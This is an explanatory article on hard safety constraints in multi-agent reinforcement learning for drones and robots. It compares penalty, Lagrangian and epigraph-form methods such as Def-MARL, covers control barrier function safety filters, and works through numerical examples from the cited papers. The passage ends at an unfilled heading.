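# Hard safety constraints in multi-agent reinforcement learning: performance against guarantees

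## What is a hard safety constraint for a team of learning agents?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several robots, vehicles or software agents learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. A hard safety constraint is a condition on their behavior that must hold at every moment of every run. For example, two aircraft must never come closer than a set distance, or a motor must never exceed its torque limit. Such constraints are hard to combine with trial and error because agents can improve on average and still violate a constraint in some runs.

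In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) flew three Crazyflie quadcopters, which are palm-sized research drones, under the constraint that no two could come within 0.5 m of each other. The drones had to pass through two shared waypoints and then fly to separate landing spots. The test compared two policies, which here are neural networks that turn an agent's observations into actions. In both flights, a safety filter replaced any proposed action that broke the safety condition with the nearest action that satisfied it. The drones whose policy had been trained with the filter finished in 12.95 seconds. Those whose policy had been trained without it took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint while the others were passing, so that drone missed the waypoint and had to come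 round again.

The same problem arises when cars change lanes and when controllers keep a power grid's voltage within limits. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So et al., 2025) lists autonomous vehicles and power systems among the applications.

### From one learning agent to several

Reinforcement learning with a single agent is a loop. At each time step the environment is in some state, which for a drone might be its position and velocity. The agent takes an action, say an acceleration. The environment moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. Its policy π starts out more or less random, and training shifts it toward actions that led to more reward. The quantity to maximize is the return, which Kushwaha, Ravish and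 colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write as an expected discounted sum:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for action aₜ in state sₜ, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away still counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Learned policies get their foresight from including these later rewards. For example, a drone can learn to slow down now and let another one through if that brings more reward later.

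In a team, each agent usually sees only part of the state. In the model that Choi and colleagues use, a drone observes its own goal and the neighbors within 4 m, and it must act on that observation alone. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each drone could choose among five accelerations, three drones would have 125 joint choices and eight would have 390,625. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that treating the team as one large agent soon becomes impractical as the team grows. Because the other agents are learning too, the consequences of each action also keep changing during training.

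The usual answer is centralized training with decentralized execution, in which agents learn with access to everyone's state but act only on local observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes it as the most common of three arrangements; the other two centralize both phases or neither. Training typically takes place in a simulator, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), because a simulator can supply information that no real drone would have. In the common form, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a critic Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) takes the global state and the actions of all N agents and estimates the return, while each agent's policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) takes only that agent's own observation oᵢ. The critic is used only during training, where it helps determine whether one drone's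 hesitation was good for the team.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) lists swarm robotics, autonomous vehicles and multi-drone systems as natural uses for this arrangement. This affects safety because a critic with the full state can score a near miss with a drone behind a wall, but the policy in flight still has to avoid that drone without seeing it.

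### Four meanings of "safe"

Let h be the distance between two drones minus 0.5 m, so that a state is safe when h is at least 0. There are several ways to require this of a learning system, and papers that call their agents safe may mean any of them.

The simplest way to discourage unsafe behavior is to subtract points from the reward for each violation, but this lets agents trade safety for reward. If a collision loses 100 points and a shortcut with a 1% chance of collision gains 2, taking the shortcut increases the expected reward, since the expected loss is 1 point. A penalty changes the objective, as Zhang and colleagues note in the epigraph-form paper, and even the best policy for the changed objective may still break the constraint.

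A budget on expected total cost keeps safety separate from the reward. Each violating step incurs a cost c, say 1, and the expected discounted sum of these costs must not exceed a limit d. With one agent this is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP); with several it is a constrained Markov game. The form is popular partly because costs add up just as rewards do, as *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains, so the same learning methods apply. But optimization will tend to use up the whole budget. Suppose a fast policy collides once in 20 runs and a slow one never does. Under a budget of 0.01 collisions per run, the team can use the fast policy in one run out of five and meet the limit exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Eitan Altman that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomize.

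A chance constraint requires h to stay at least 0 throughout a run with probability at least 1 − δ. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this is not equivalent to a budget on expected cost. The probability of at least one violation is at most the expected number of violating steps, so a budget of at most δ on that number implies the chance constraint, but the reverse does not hold. Discounting weakens this implication because later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 adds only about 0.05 to the discounted cost.

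The hard constraint requires h to be at least 0 at every step, in every run. Choi and colleagues' condition also covers the time between decisions, which matters because two of their drones flying straight at each other at the top speed of 1 m/s get 20 cm closer in the tenth of a second between commands. Kushwaha and colleagues give other cases where even one violation is too many, including the torque limit of a robot arm (exceeding it once can ruin the hardware) and the altitude corridor of a drone.

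Three invented records show how the last three requirements come apart, if the observed frequencies stand for the true ones.

| Record over 100 runs | At most 0.01 expected violating steps per run | At most 0.01 probability of any violation | No violation at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run has a single violating step | met | met | broken |
| One run has 50 violating steps | broken (0.5) | met | broken |
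| No run has a violating step | met | met | met |

If the violation in the first row is a collision, the team crashes once in 100 runs and exactly meets its budget. It has about a 63% chance of crashing at least once more in its next 100 runs.

A policy can also meet its overall budget and still behave unacceptably after certain histories, as Gan and Mandal (2026) point out in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. For example, if 5% of runs take a drone into a narrow passage, and a drone in the passage has a 20% risk of colliding, the average is only 0.01 collisions per run. Gan and Mandal therefore bound the expected future cost after every history that can occur. This is much stricter than a budget counted from the start, but it is still a bound on an expectation. For a single agent, *Safe Score Matching* (2026) replaces the aggregate constraint with one on every step, because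 even an optimal solution to the aggregate problem can include individual runs that violate the constraint.

If costs can never be negative, requiring the average cost to be zero creates a hard constraint in theory, because violations must then have probability zero. If the averaged quantity can be negative in safe states, those negative values can cancel out violations elsewhere, so Zhang and colleagues count only the violating part in their method DGPPO. Most algorithms for constrained problems use a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty on violations, and the epigraph-form paper reports that such training becomes unstable when the permitted violation is zero.

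Stricter requirements usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues observe. Every policy that satisfies the hard constraint also satisfies the budget, so the best policy under the budget scores at least as well as the best policy under the hard constraint. This doesn't establish how large the difference is, and for three drones in an open field it might be zero.

### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee is a theorem that a constraint will hold, given stated assumptions about the dynamics, the sensing and the other agents. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) is unusually explicit about the assumptions behind its safety theorem for each agent. The state must remain in a bounded region, the constraint function must be smooth, and some safe state must exist. A further technical condition amounts to the agent having enough control inputs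 to handle all its active constraints at once. A robot in the plane with two inputs can therefore have at most two active constraints. If three neighbors are at exactly the minimum distance, the theorem no longer applies.

The drone flights rely on a narrower theorem. Choi and colleagues prove safety for two agents that have known dynamics and cooperate to avoid each other, but not for three or more agents that meet at once. When they simulated eight air taxis merging into one corridor, their best method still left vehicles closer than the permitted distance in 0.021% of the recorded data.

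Other guarantees are probabilistic. Mestres and colleagues bound how far a policy can exceed its safety limit over K rounds of training. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is a failure probability chosen in advance for each round. With 1,000 rounds and δ̄ = 0.0001, that probability is at least 90%. Part of the permitted excess shrinks as the number of trial runs grows. Another part comes from systematic error in the estimates, which more runs do not remove. They trained a humanoid robot and a drone with a practical version of the algorithm, which they acknowledge does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

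### How experiments measure safety and performance

Experiments use several measures that are not interchangeable. The safety rate is the share of agents that break no constraint during a whole test run. The near-collision rate in Choi and colleagues' work is the share of the recorded data in which agents are closer than the safety distance, which does not mean that they touch. Performance measures include the share of goals reached and the travel time. Some papers also give a success rate. In the drone tests of the epigraph-form paper, a run succeeds only if the team covers every goal and every agent stays safe throughout.

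These measures are not interchangeable. If two of eight drones are too close to each other for five time steps of a 500-step run, the near-collision rate is 1%. The safety rate is 75%, because two of the eight agents broke the constraint, and the run is a failure by the strict definition.

The same safety rate also means more violating agents in a larger team. Zhang and colleagues trained their epigraph-form method, Def-MARL, with 8 agents and tested it with up to 512, where the safety rate was 99.5%. That is impressive for a team 64 times larger than the one in training, but it means that between two and three agents broke the constraint in an average run. With 32 agents the rate was 99.8%, or about one violating agent in every 16 runs.

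Reaching goals does not imply safety either. Choi and colleagues trained DGPPO with four agents and tested it with eight in a more demanding layout. The agents reached 100% of their goals, but the near-collision rate was 9.1%. With four agents and random starting positions, they reached 96% of their goals and the near-collision rate was 0.04%. The original DGPPO paper reports safety rates close to 100% for teams of three to seven. The two papers' results come from different tasks and measures, so they do not contradict each other and cannot be compared directly.

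### What learning and control theory contribute

The clearest benefit of learning is coordination. In one of the Def-MARL hardware tests, three drones had to get through a narrow corridor and cover three goals that were not assigned in advance. They learned to go through one at a time and succeeded from all 16 starting positions. Zhang and colleagues compared this with model predictive control, which uses a model of the dynamics to plan a short stretch ahead and replans at every step. A central planner for the whole team succeeded in none of the 16 runs. Only the drones nearest the goals tried to reach them, and the rest stayed on the wrong side of the corridor. When each drone planned for itself, assuming the others would keep their current velocity, the team succeeded in 62.5% of runs. In some of the failures, drones came too close to each other, after which the planning problem had no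 solution.

The learned policy did this without a model of the dynamics. DGPPO also learns under unknown dynamics, with limited sensing and changing neighbors. However, the corridor test compares the learned policy with two planners, and none of the three had a proof that it would stay safe.

Control theory can supply a theorem that guarantees safety. Barrier functions and reachability analysis turn a model of the dynamics into a condition on each action. As long as the assumptions hold and every action meets the condition, the state stays safe whatever the learned policy proposes. This works well for two cooperating drones with known dynamics. But a filter built on such a condition corrects one action at a time, making the smallest immediate change that meets the condition. Zhang and colleagues warn in the DGPPO paper that this can be shortsighted and lead to deadlock, where the agents are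 safe but none can make progress.

Choi and colleagues' two flights give a first idea of how much of the lost performance comes from the methods. Both flights used the same 0.5 m rule and the same filter. The faster team finished in 12.95 seconds, so the rule allows a flight that fast. At least 12.34 of the slower team's 25.29 seconds were therefore conservatism, meaning performance given up beyond what the safety constraint requires.

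## Why do penalties and Lagrange multipliers not guarantee zero violations?

A large enough collision penalty makes the safe choice better on average, but agents still have to learn this from experience, which is hard when collisions are rare. Suppose a delivery robot gains 2 units of reward by cutting through a crossing instead of waiting, but collides with probability 0.001. Waiting is better on average only if the penalty exceeds 2/0.001 = 2,000 units. At that penalty, a robot that cuts through gains 2 units in about 999 of every 1,000 runs and loses about 2,000 in the other. The penalty's standard deviation across runs is 2,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 63 units, compared with a gain of 2.

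In 1,000 runs through the crossing, the robot has a 37% chance of seeing no collision, in which case cutting through looks like a pure gain. Raising the penalty helps only partly. With a penalty of 4,000 units, cutting through loses 2 units on average, but the standard deviation is about 126, so the average loss reaches twice its standard error only after about 16,000 runs. Larger penalties reduce the number of runs needed toward 4,000 but never below it, because the noise grows in proportion to the penalty.

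*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) makes this argument for cars. In its model, an accident-free drive has a return between −1 and 1, and an accident, which has probability p, has a return of −r. To deter accidents, r must be much larger than 1/p. The variance of the return then grows with pr², which is also much larger than 1/p. In the crossing example, pr² is 0.001 × 2,000² = 4,000, which gives a standard deviation of about 63. The usual policy-gradient method multiplies each run's return by a term that describes how the policy's parameters affected the chosen actions, so high variance in the return makes the updates noisy.

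Their remedy was to take safety out of the learned part of the system. A learned policy chooses what they call desires, which serve comfortable driving, and a non-learned planner turns those desires into a trajectory under hard constraints.

The argument applies when accidents happen at their natural rate in the training runs. A simulator can start many runs just before a conflict, which makes collisions common and reduces the noise. A penalty for near misses also gives more frequent feedback, though it changes the objective again. But as the policy improves, its collisions tend to become rare again, and each batch of runs contains less evidence about the remaining ones.

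### Letting the penalty adjust itself

Choosing the right penalty in advance requires knowing how likely a collision is and how much the agents gain by risking one. The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training instead. Let J(π) be the expected reward, C(π) the expected cost of violations and d the budget. The policy maximizes

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

while the multiplier λ, the price per unit of violation, follows the rule

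λ ← max{0, λ + η(C(π) − d)}

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the team is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose each collision at the crossing counts as 1 and the limit is 0.0005 collisions per run. When λ is below 2,000, the robot does better by cutting through, which causes 0.001 collisions per run, so λ rises. When λ is above 2,000, it does better by waiting, which causes no collisions, so λ falls. Training therefore pushes λ toward 2,000, and the policy either alternates between cutting through and waiting or settles near a mixture in which the robot cuts through in half of its runs. That mixture meets the limit exactly but still causes a collision about once in 2,000 runs. The rare-event problem also remains, because the learner has to estimate C(π) from samples. If the robot always cuts through and each update uses 1,000 runs, 37% of the updates contain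 no collision and lower λ, even though the true collision rate is twice the limit.

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, developed two algorithms of this family for teams, and published a journal version in 2023. Each agent has its own costs and budgets, and all agents share one reward. In the algorithm with the stronger theory, MACPO, the agents update their policies one after another in small steps. The theory rests on an upper bound for each agent's expected cost after an update:

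new cost ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν Σₕ D(πʰ, π̄ʰ), with ν = 4γA/(1 − γ)²

The predicted change depends only on the agent's own new policy. D measures how much agent h's action probabilities have changed in the state where they changed most. A is the largest amount by which a single action can raise or lower the expected cost. If every agent keeps this upper bound within its budget, no update lowers the reward, and every resulting policy meets the expected-cost budgets.

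This guarantee is strong because it covers training as well as the final policy, but it applies to an average over runs and permits only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600, so keeping the last term below 0.01 requires a total change D below about 0.00000025. With a budget of zero, the bound permits no step at all. If a team never violates its constraints, a new policy can only raise its cost or leave it unchanged, so the predicted change is at least zero. Any change in the policy also makes the last term positive, which puts the upper bound above zero, so the team would have to keep its starting policy.

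The theorem does not cover the practical versions of these algorithms, which use approximations to make learning feasible. Finding the largest policy change over all states is intractable for a neural network, so practical MACPO limits the average change instead. According to *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), it also replaces reward and cost with linear approximations, shortens the step until the estimates look acceptable, and, when it finds no feasible update, takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian is simpler. It scores each action by its estimated effect on reward minus λ times its estimated effect on cost, and clips the change in each action's probability. *SafeDiSTL* points out that neither practical algorithm ensures that every run satisfies the constraints.

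### Why a zero budget destabilizes training

Setting d to zero looks like the obvious way to get a hard constraint out of these methods. Zhang and colleagues show in the Def-MARL paper why it causes trouble. They minimize a task cost J, which is the negative of the reward, under the condition that the total violation is zero:

C(π) = Σₖ max{0, −h(xₖ)} ≤ 0

With a zero violation budget, the Lagrangian is J(π) + λC(π), and its derivative with respect to λ is C(π). This is a sum of terms that are zero or positive, so λ can rise but never fall. A batch of runs without collisions leaves λ unchanged, whereas with a positive budget it would lower λ. Agents explore during training, so occasional violations keep occurring, and each one raises λ again.

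The gradient with respect to the policy is ∇J + λ∇C. As λ grows, each violation has a larger effect on the update, until one bad run can outweigh all the information about the task in the batch. This causes sudden drops in performance during training, or convergence to a poor policy.

The official code of MAPPO-Lagrangian largely avoids this by updating the multiplier λ at a rate of only 10⁻⁷, so λ stays close to its initial value and works like a fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues raised the rate to 0.003, the smallest value at which the constraint affected training, and training was much less stable than with their own method.

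They also tried a variant that uses the worst moment of a run instead of the sum over time. A run that stays safe has a positive worst margin, so λ could in principle fall in this variant. At a rate of 0.1, the policy was unsafe. At 0.2 and 0.3, training was unstable, λ kept rising, and the final task cost was much higher. The one-way multiplier therefore probably does not fully explain the instability, although the derivation is correct for the usual form.

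### Def-MARL replaces the price with a cost limit

Def-MARL, the method behind the three-drone corridor flights, has no multiplier. Let H(π) be the smallest margin h that any agent has at any moment of a run. The problem is to minimize J(π) subject to H(π) ≥ 0. Def-MARL introduces a number z, an upper limit on the task cost, and makes that limit as small as possible:

minimize z subject to J(π) ≤ z and H(π) ≥ 0

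Optimization theory calls this the epigraph form, after the region above a function's graph, and it has the same solution as the original problem. A single condition can express both constraints:

F(π, z) = max{−H(π), J(π) − z} ≤ 0

The problem then splits into an inner and an outer problem. The inner problem is to find the policy that minimizes F for a given z. The outer problem is to find the smallest z for which that minimum is at most zero.

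Suppose that cutting through the crossing has a task cost of 10 and a worst margin of −0.2, while waiting has a task cost of 12 and a worst margin of 0.3. At z = 11, cutting through gives F = 0.2 and waiting gives F = 1. Both are positive, so neither choice is both safe and within the limit. At z = 12, waiting gives F = 0 and meets both conditions. Every smaller limit fails, so the solution is z = 12 and the robot waits, with no need to find a penalty that makes waiting worthwhile.

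Training is steadier because the formula adds z to the cost instead of multiplying anything by it, so a large z doesn't produce large gradients. Training improves the safety margin when the limit is generous, because −H is then the larger term, and reduces the task cost when the limit is tight and J − z is larger.

Reinforcement learning also needs a way to break a whole run into single steps. Def-MARL does this by treating z as the amount the team may still spend. If a step costs l, the remaining limit is

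zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − l(xₖ, uₖ)

and the value of F satisfies

F(xₖ, zₖ) = max{−h(xₖ), F(xₖ₊₁, zₖ₊₁)}

This relation makes it possible to use ordinary methods for learning value functions. During training, the algorithm draws starting states and limits z at random, and one policy network learns to act for any z. A central network predicts the task cost from the global state, and a second network predicts each agent's worst future margin from that agent's own observation.

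During execution, the agents have to find the right z without the central network, and Zhang and colleagues prove that they can. Each agent searches for the smallest zᵢ at which its own predicted margin is safe, and the right z for the team is the largest zᵢ. Each agent has to share only its zᵢ with the agents it is connected to. The proof assumes that no two values of z lead to the same task cost.

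Def-MARL's safety claim holds for the exact optimal policy and value function. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't carry over to networks with training errors, and that the framework leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays. So although Def-MARL formulates the hard constraint correctly, the trained policy is not guaranteed to meet it.

### Def-MARL in simulation and in flight

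The simulations covered six tasks with point-like agents that control their acceleration and two in which several agents jointly control a running robot behind a moving wall. Zhang and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested it from 32 starting conditions. For comparison, they used fixed penalties with weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, and MAPPO-Lagrangian with initial multipliers of 1 and 5.

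A penalty weight of 0.02 or an initial Lagrange multiplier of 1 generally gave low task costs and frequent violations. A weight of 0.5 or a multiplier of 5 gave safe behavior with high task costs. In the simulated corridor task, the agents left one of their number behind under the light settings and gave up on the goals entirely under the heavy ones. No setting did well in every environment. Def-MARL used the same settings everywhere and was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives, at a much lower task cost. Much of the extra task cost under the heavy penalties therefore came from being more cautious than the constraint required for a similar safety rate.

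Def-MARL did not reach zero violations in these tests. In the six tasks with three point-like agents, its safety rate lay between 97.9% and 99.0%. The remaining violations come at least partly from errors in the predicted margin, so the method includes a buffer. It redefines h to jump at the boundary, from at least 0.5 in safe states to at most −0.5 in unsafe ones, and each agent then requires its predicted worst margin to be at least ξ. The main experiments used ξ = 0.4. In a task where three agents had to spread out along a line, varying ξ gave these results:

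| Buffer ξ | Safety rate | Task cost (± one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 93.4% | 0.102 ± 0.035 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 ± 0.044 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 ± 0.540 |
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 0.127 ± 0.061 |

The average cost rises by about 25% from the first row to the last, but the size of this apparent trade of performance for safety is uncertain because every spread is larger than the total difference of 0.025. The spread of 0.540 is about ten times as large as the neighboring ones and may be a misprint. The constraint itself may also not be the cause of the increase, because the buffer compensates for prediction errors that a better network wouldn't make.

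The method's only other important setting is the largest limit z sampled during training. Raising or lowering it by up to half made little difference. At a quarter of the usual value, the safety rate fell from 99.0% to 93.8% because agents sometimes needed limits they had never seen in training. At twice the usual value, the safety rate stayed at 99.0%, but the average cost rose from 0.162 to 0.228.

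GPU memory limited centralized training to 16 agents. Tests with up to 512 agents kept the same agent density as in training. The 99.5% safety rate with 512 agents came from a version in which each agent used its own zᵢ and shared nothing. When connected agents agreed on the largest zᵢ, as the theorem requires, the safety rate was 99.9%, or about one violating agent in every two runs, and the average task cost was also lower. With three agents, sharing made no consistent difference.

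In the corridor flights, Def-MARL succeeded from all 16 starting positions and the central planner from none, but the planner's failure had little to do with safety. Its task cost was the sum of the distances from each goal to the nearest drone. Moving the nearest drone forward therefore improved the plan, and the optimizer had no small change that would bring the others through. When Zhang and colleagues assigned each drone a goal in advance, the same planner succeeded in 87.5% of runs, although a drone still sometimes got stuck behind the corridor. The drones that planned separately also had preassigned goals, so their 62.5% success rate was on an easier version of the task. Def-MARL had no assigned goals and also succeeded in all nine flights with seven drones in the same space.

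A second task compares safety more cleanly. Two drones had to keep a moving target in view without entering a zone around it, again from 16 starting positions. Def-MARL's learned policy and the central planner, which had full information, were safe in every run, though 16 runs can't rule out rare failures. The separate planners were safe in 43.75% of runs. The target was out of view for an average of 85.5 time steps with Def-MARL, 206 with the central planner and 251 with the separate planners. The Def-MARL drones had learned to wait on different sides of the obstacles and take turns.

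### Methods that keep an expected-cost budget

Several recent methods keep the budget and address other difficulties of large teams, such as privacy, scale and shared responsibility. Each method provides a different guarantee.

*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets each agent's policy depend on the states and policy parameters of nearby agents. Each agent has its own budget on an expected discounted sum. Agents share multipliers and policy parameters only with immediate neighbors and estimate those of the others, to avoid broadcasting private information. The paper tests the algorithm on a wireless network in which agents maximize the number of packets they send under individual transmission budgets. A constraint on an expected sum suits this task because one extra transmission does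 no lasting harm.

Their theorem proves convergence to an approximate stationary point, where small changes in the policies or multipliers bring almost no improvement. The approximation error is of order γ to the power (κ+1)/κₚ, where γ is the discount factor, κ is the number of network links across which an agent gathers information, and κₚ is the number across which policies depend on each other. With κₚ = 1 and κ = 10, this factor is 0.31 for γ = 0.9 but 0.90 for γ = 0.99, so far-sighted agents need information from much farther away in the network for the same accuracy.

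The theory also caps the multipliers, and Dai and colleagues assume that some stationary point lies within the cap. But by their definition, a policy can exceed its budget and still count as stationary if its multiplier has reached the cap. The theorem therefore describes the end of training and gives no assurance about individual runs.

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, use the multiplier during execution. Each agent learns a policy that takes λ as an input, much as a Def-MARL agent takes z. The agents adjust λ according to how well they are meeting the constraint, and exchange their values with neighbors until they roughly agree. The constraint is that the long-run average of a total, such as the electricity use of many buildings, stays below a capacity. The paper proves a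 bound on the violation, and this bound shrinks as the network becomes better connected and as agents exchange values more often. The bound isn't zero, and because the constraint applies to the average, it allows temporary overloads.

The method scales to 1,000 agents because it assumes that no agent's actions affect another agent's state. In the power-grid simulations, agents that didn't exchange λ stayed within capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely. Agents that exchanged it stayed within capacity and met demand, at a cost within 0.2% of a central controller's. The assumptions exclude collision avoidance, since the distance between two drones depends on both their positions and isn't a sum of separate contributions. The method constrains only a long-run average. MACPO, by Gu and colleagues, also constrains an average, because its budgets limit an expected discounted sum, although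 Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list it as satisfying safety at every step.

SafeDiSTL addresses violations for which a team is jointly responsible. If three robots push a package into an obstacle, a shared penalty discourages all three equally, even if two of them were pushing in a useful direction. Zheng and colleagues define the cost of a run as its worst violation and penalize each increase in it. For example, if the package comes 2 cm too close, later 5 cm and then 3 cm, the penalties are 2, 3 and 0. They use a differentiable simulator to calculate how strongly each robot's action affected the smallest margin of the run, and divide each penalty in those proportions. The multiplier still responds to the undivided cost, and its update divides by the budget d, so the method as they use it requires a positive budget. The shares are guaranteed to add up to the original cost, but no theorem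 shows that the trained policy stays within the budget, let alone that every run is safe.

The experiments used six seeds per method. In a traffic simulation where six regions send vehicles through a shared center, SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as an unconstrained team and cut the time above the center's capacity to 0.3% of the unconstrained level. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian also nearly eliminated overloads, but completed only 47.6% and 42.5% as many trips. A variant of SafeDiSTL that divided the penalties equally completed 78.6%, with overload time at 0.5%. In this task, the gain seems to come from penalizing a violation only when it is worse than all earlier ones, rather than from assigning responsibility.

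Assigning responsibility mattered much more when the robots had to push a package past one obstacle. SafeDiSTL reached the goal without violating the required clearance in 35.6% of runs, compared with 5.6% for the best equal-division variant. MAPPO-Lagrangian did so in 7.0% of runs, slightly less than the unconstrained team's 8.8%, and MACPO never reached the goal. SafeDiSTL shares one policy network among the robots, while the two older algorithms train a separate one for each, so the equal-division variants are a fairer comparison. Even with SafeDiSTL, the package came too close to the obstacle in 18% of runs. A budget on the expected violation can allow this if the violations are small enough on average.

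## How do barrier functions and reachability analysis keep agents safe?

Control theory uses forward invariance to prove that every run stays safe. A set of states is forward invariant if every run that starts in it stays in it. If the set contains only safe states, a run that starts there never breaks the constraint.

The safe set has to leave out states that are safe at the moment but from which the agents can no longer avoid harm. For example, two trains 100 m apart on one track have not collided yet, but if they are approaching each other at 50 m/s each, no brakes will prevent a collision. The main difficulty is working out which states to leave out. With barrier functions, an engineer usually proposes a set and then proves that the agents can stay in it. Reachability analysis computes the largest such set from the dynamics.

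### The barrier condition

Suppose the set consists of all states where a smooth function h is at least 0. A run can leave it only by crossing the boundary, where h = 0. For a system without control inputs, the set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state on the boundary, a classical result called Nagumo's theorem. This puts no condition on the interior, so a controller built directly on it would intervene abruptly and only at the boundary. Some earlier barrier methods instead required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, which would prevent two robots from ever moving closer together if h measured the distance between them.

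Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, proposed a condition between these extremes. In its simplest form it is

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

with a positive gain α. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of decrease. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes this step as extending the boundary condition to the whole safe set.

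The proof that h stays at least 0 takes one line. By the product rule,

d/dt (e^(αt) h) = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0

so e^(αt) h(t) never falls below its starting value h(0), and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt)

The right-hand side is never negative if h(0) is at least 0. For example, with h(0) = 1.5 m and α = 1, at least 0.55 m of margin remains after one second and at least 0.07 m after three.

The same inequality also describes recovery from a violation. If a gust pushes two robots 10 cm closer than the safety distance, and their actions still satisfy the condition with α = 1, the violation shrinks to at most 1.4 cm within two seconds. Ames and colleagues also allow αh to be replaced with any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that equals zero when h is zero. They prove that every bounded forward invariant set satisfies this general condition for some such function, so the condition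 doesn't rule out any bounded set that is safe.

A computer issues commands in steps of length Δt, and the discrete-time condition is

hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − αΔt) hₖ, which gives hₖ ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀

With α = 1 and ten commands a second, the margin h may shrink by at most 10% per step. The product αΔt must not exceed 1, because the bound would otherwise allow h to become negative in a single step.

Satisfying the continuous condition at the start of a step doesn't always ensure the discrete one, because the rate of change can worsen before the next command. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) prove that the continuous condition is enough for robots that control their velocity and must stay a minimum distance apart. Two robots moving at constant velocities never approach each other faster than they did at the start of the step, so the rate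 can't worsen before the next command.

### The filter as a quadratic program

A safety filter turns the barrier condition into a correction. Many robots have dynamics of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the action. Then dh/dt depends linearly on u, and the filter finds the nearest safe action by solving

minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

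This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimizes a quadratic function under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly.

Ames and colleagues used such programs to combine safety with a second goal, such as keeping a car at its cruising speed. They kept the barrier condition as a hard constraint but allowed deviations from the target speed, with a penalty. In a learning system, the policy's proposed action replaces the second goal.

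A case with two robots is small enough to solve by hand. The robots control their velocity directly, are 2 m apart and head straight for each other at 1 m/s each. The safety distance is 0.5 m, so h = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If v₁ and v₂ are their speeds toward each other, then dh/dt = −(v₁ + v₂), and the barrier condition becomes

v₁ + v₂ ≤ 1.5α

With α = 1, the robots may approach each other at a combined speed of at most 1.5 m/s, but they propose 2 m/s. The filter minimizes (v₁ − 1)² + (v₂ − 1)², which splits the reduction equally and slows each robot to 0.75 m/s. With α = 2, the limit is 3 m/s, so the filter leaves their speeds unchanged.

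The gain therefore determines when the filter intervenes. At these speeds, it starts to slow the robots at a distance of 2.5 m with α = 1 and at 1.5 m with α = 2. After that, if both keep proposing 1 m/s, the margin shrinks exponentially and the robots come almost to a halt just over 0.5 m apart. This is a simple case of deadlock, which occurs because the filter only limits how fast the robots approach each other and never steers them around each other.

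The filter can also move a robot that would otherwise stay still. Suppose the robots are 1.3 m apart, α is 1, and only one of them is moving, at 1 m/s toward the other. The limit on their combined approach speed is 0.8 m/s. The smallest joint change that meets this limit slows the moving robot to 0.9 m/s and makes the other back away at 0.1 m/s.

This solution requires knowing both proposals. In the cooperative filter of Choi and colleagues, both agents solve the same joint program and each carries out its own part. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, avoid this requirement by dividing each pair's allowance in advance, in proportion to the robots' maximum accelerations. In the example, an equal division would limit each robot to 0.4 m/s toward the other. The joint program permits the moving robot 0.9 m/s, but under the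 equal division it would slow to 0.4 m/s because it can't assume the other robot will leave its share unused.

Dividing the allowance greatly reduces computation. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, one joint program for 100 robots took 238 milliseconds per step on a laptop, even though it ignored pairs too far apart to matter. Dividing the allowance cut this to 8 milliseconds.

### Robots that control their acceleration

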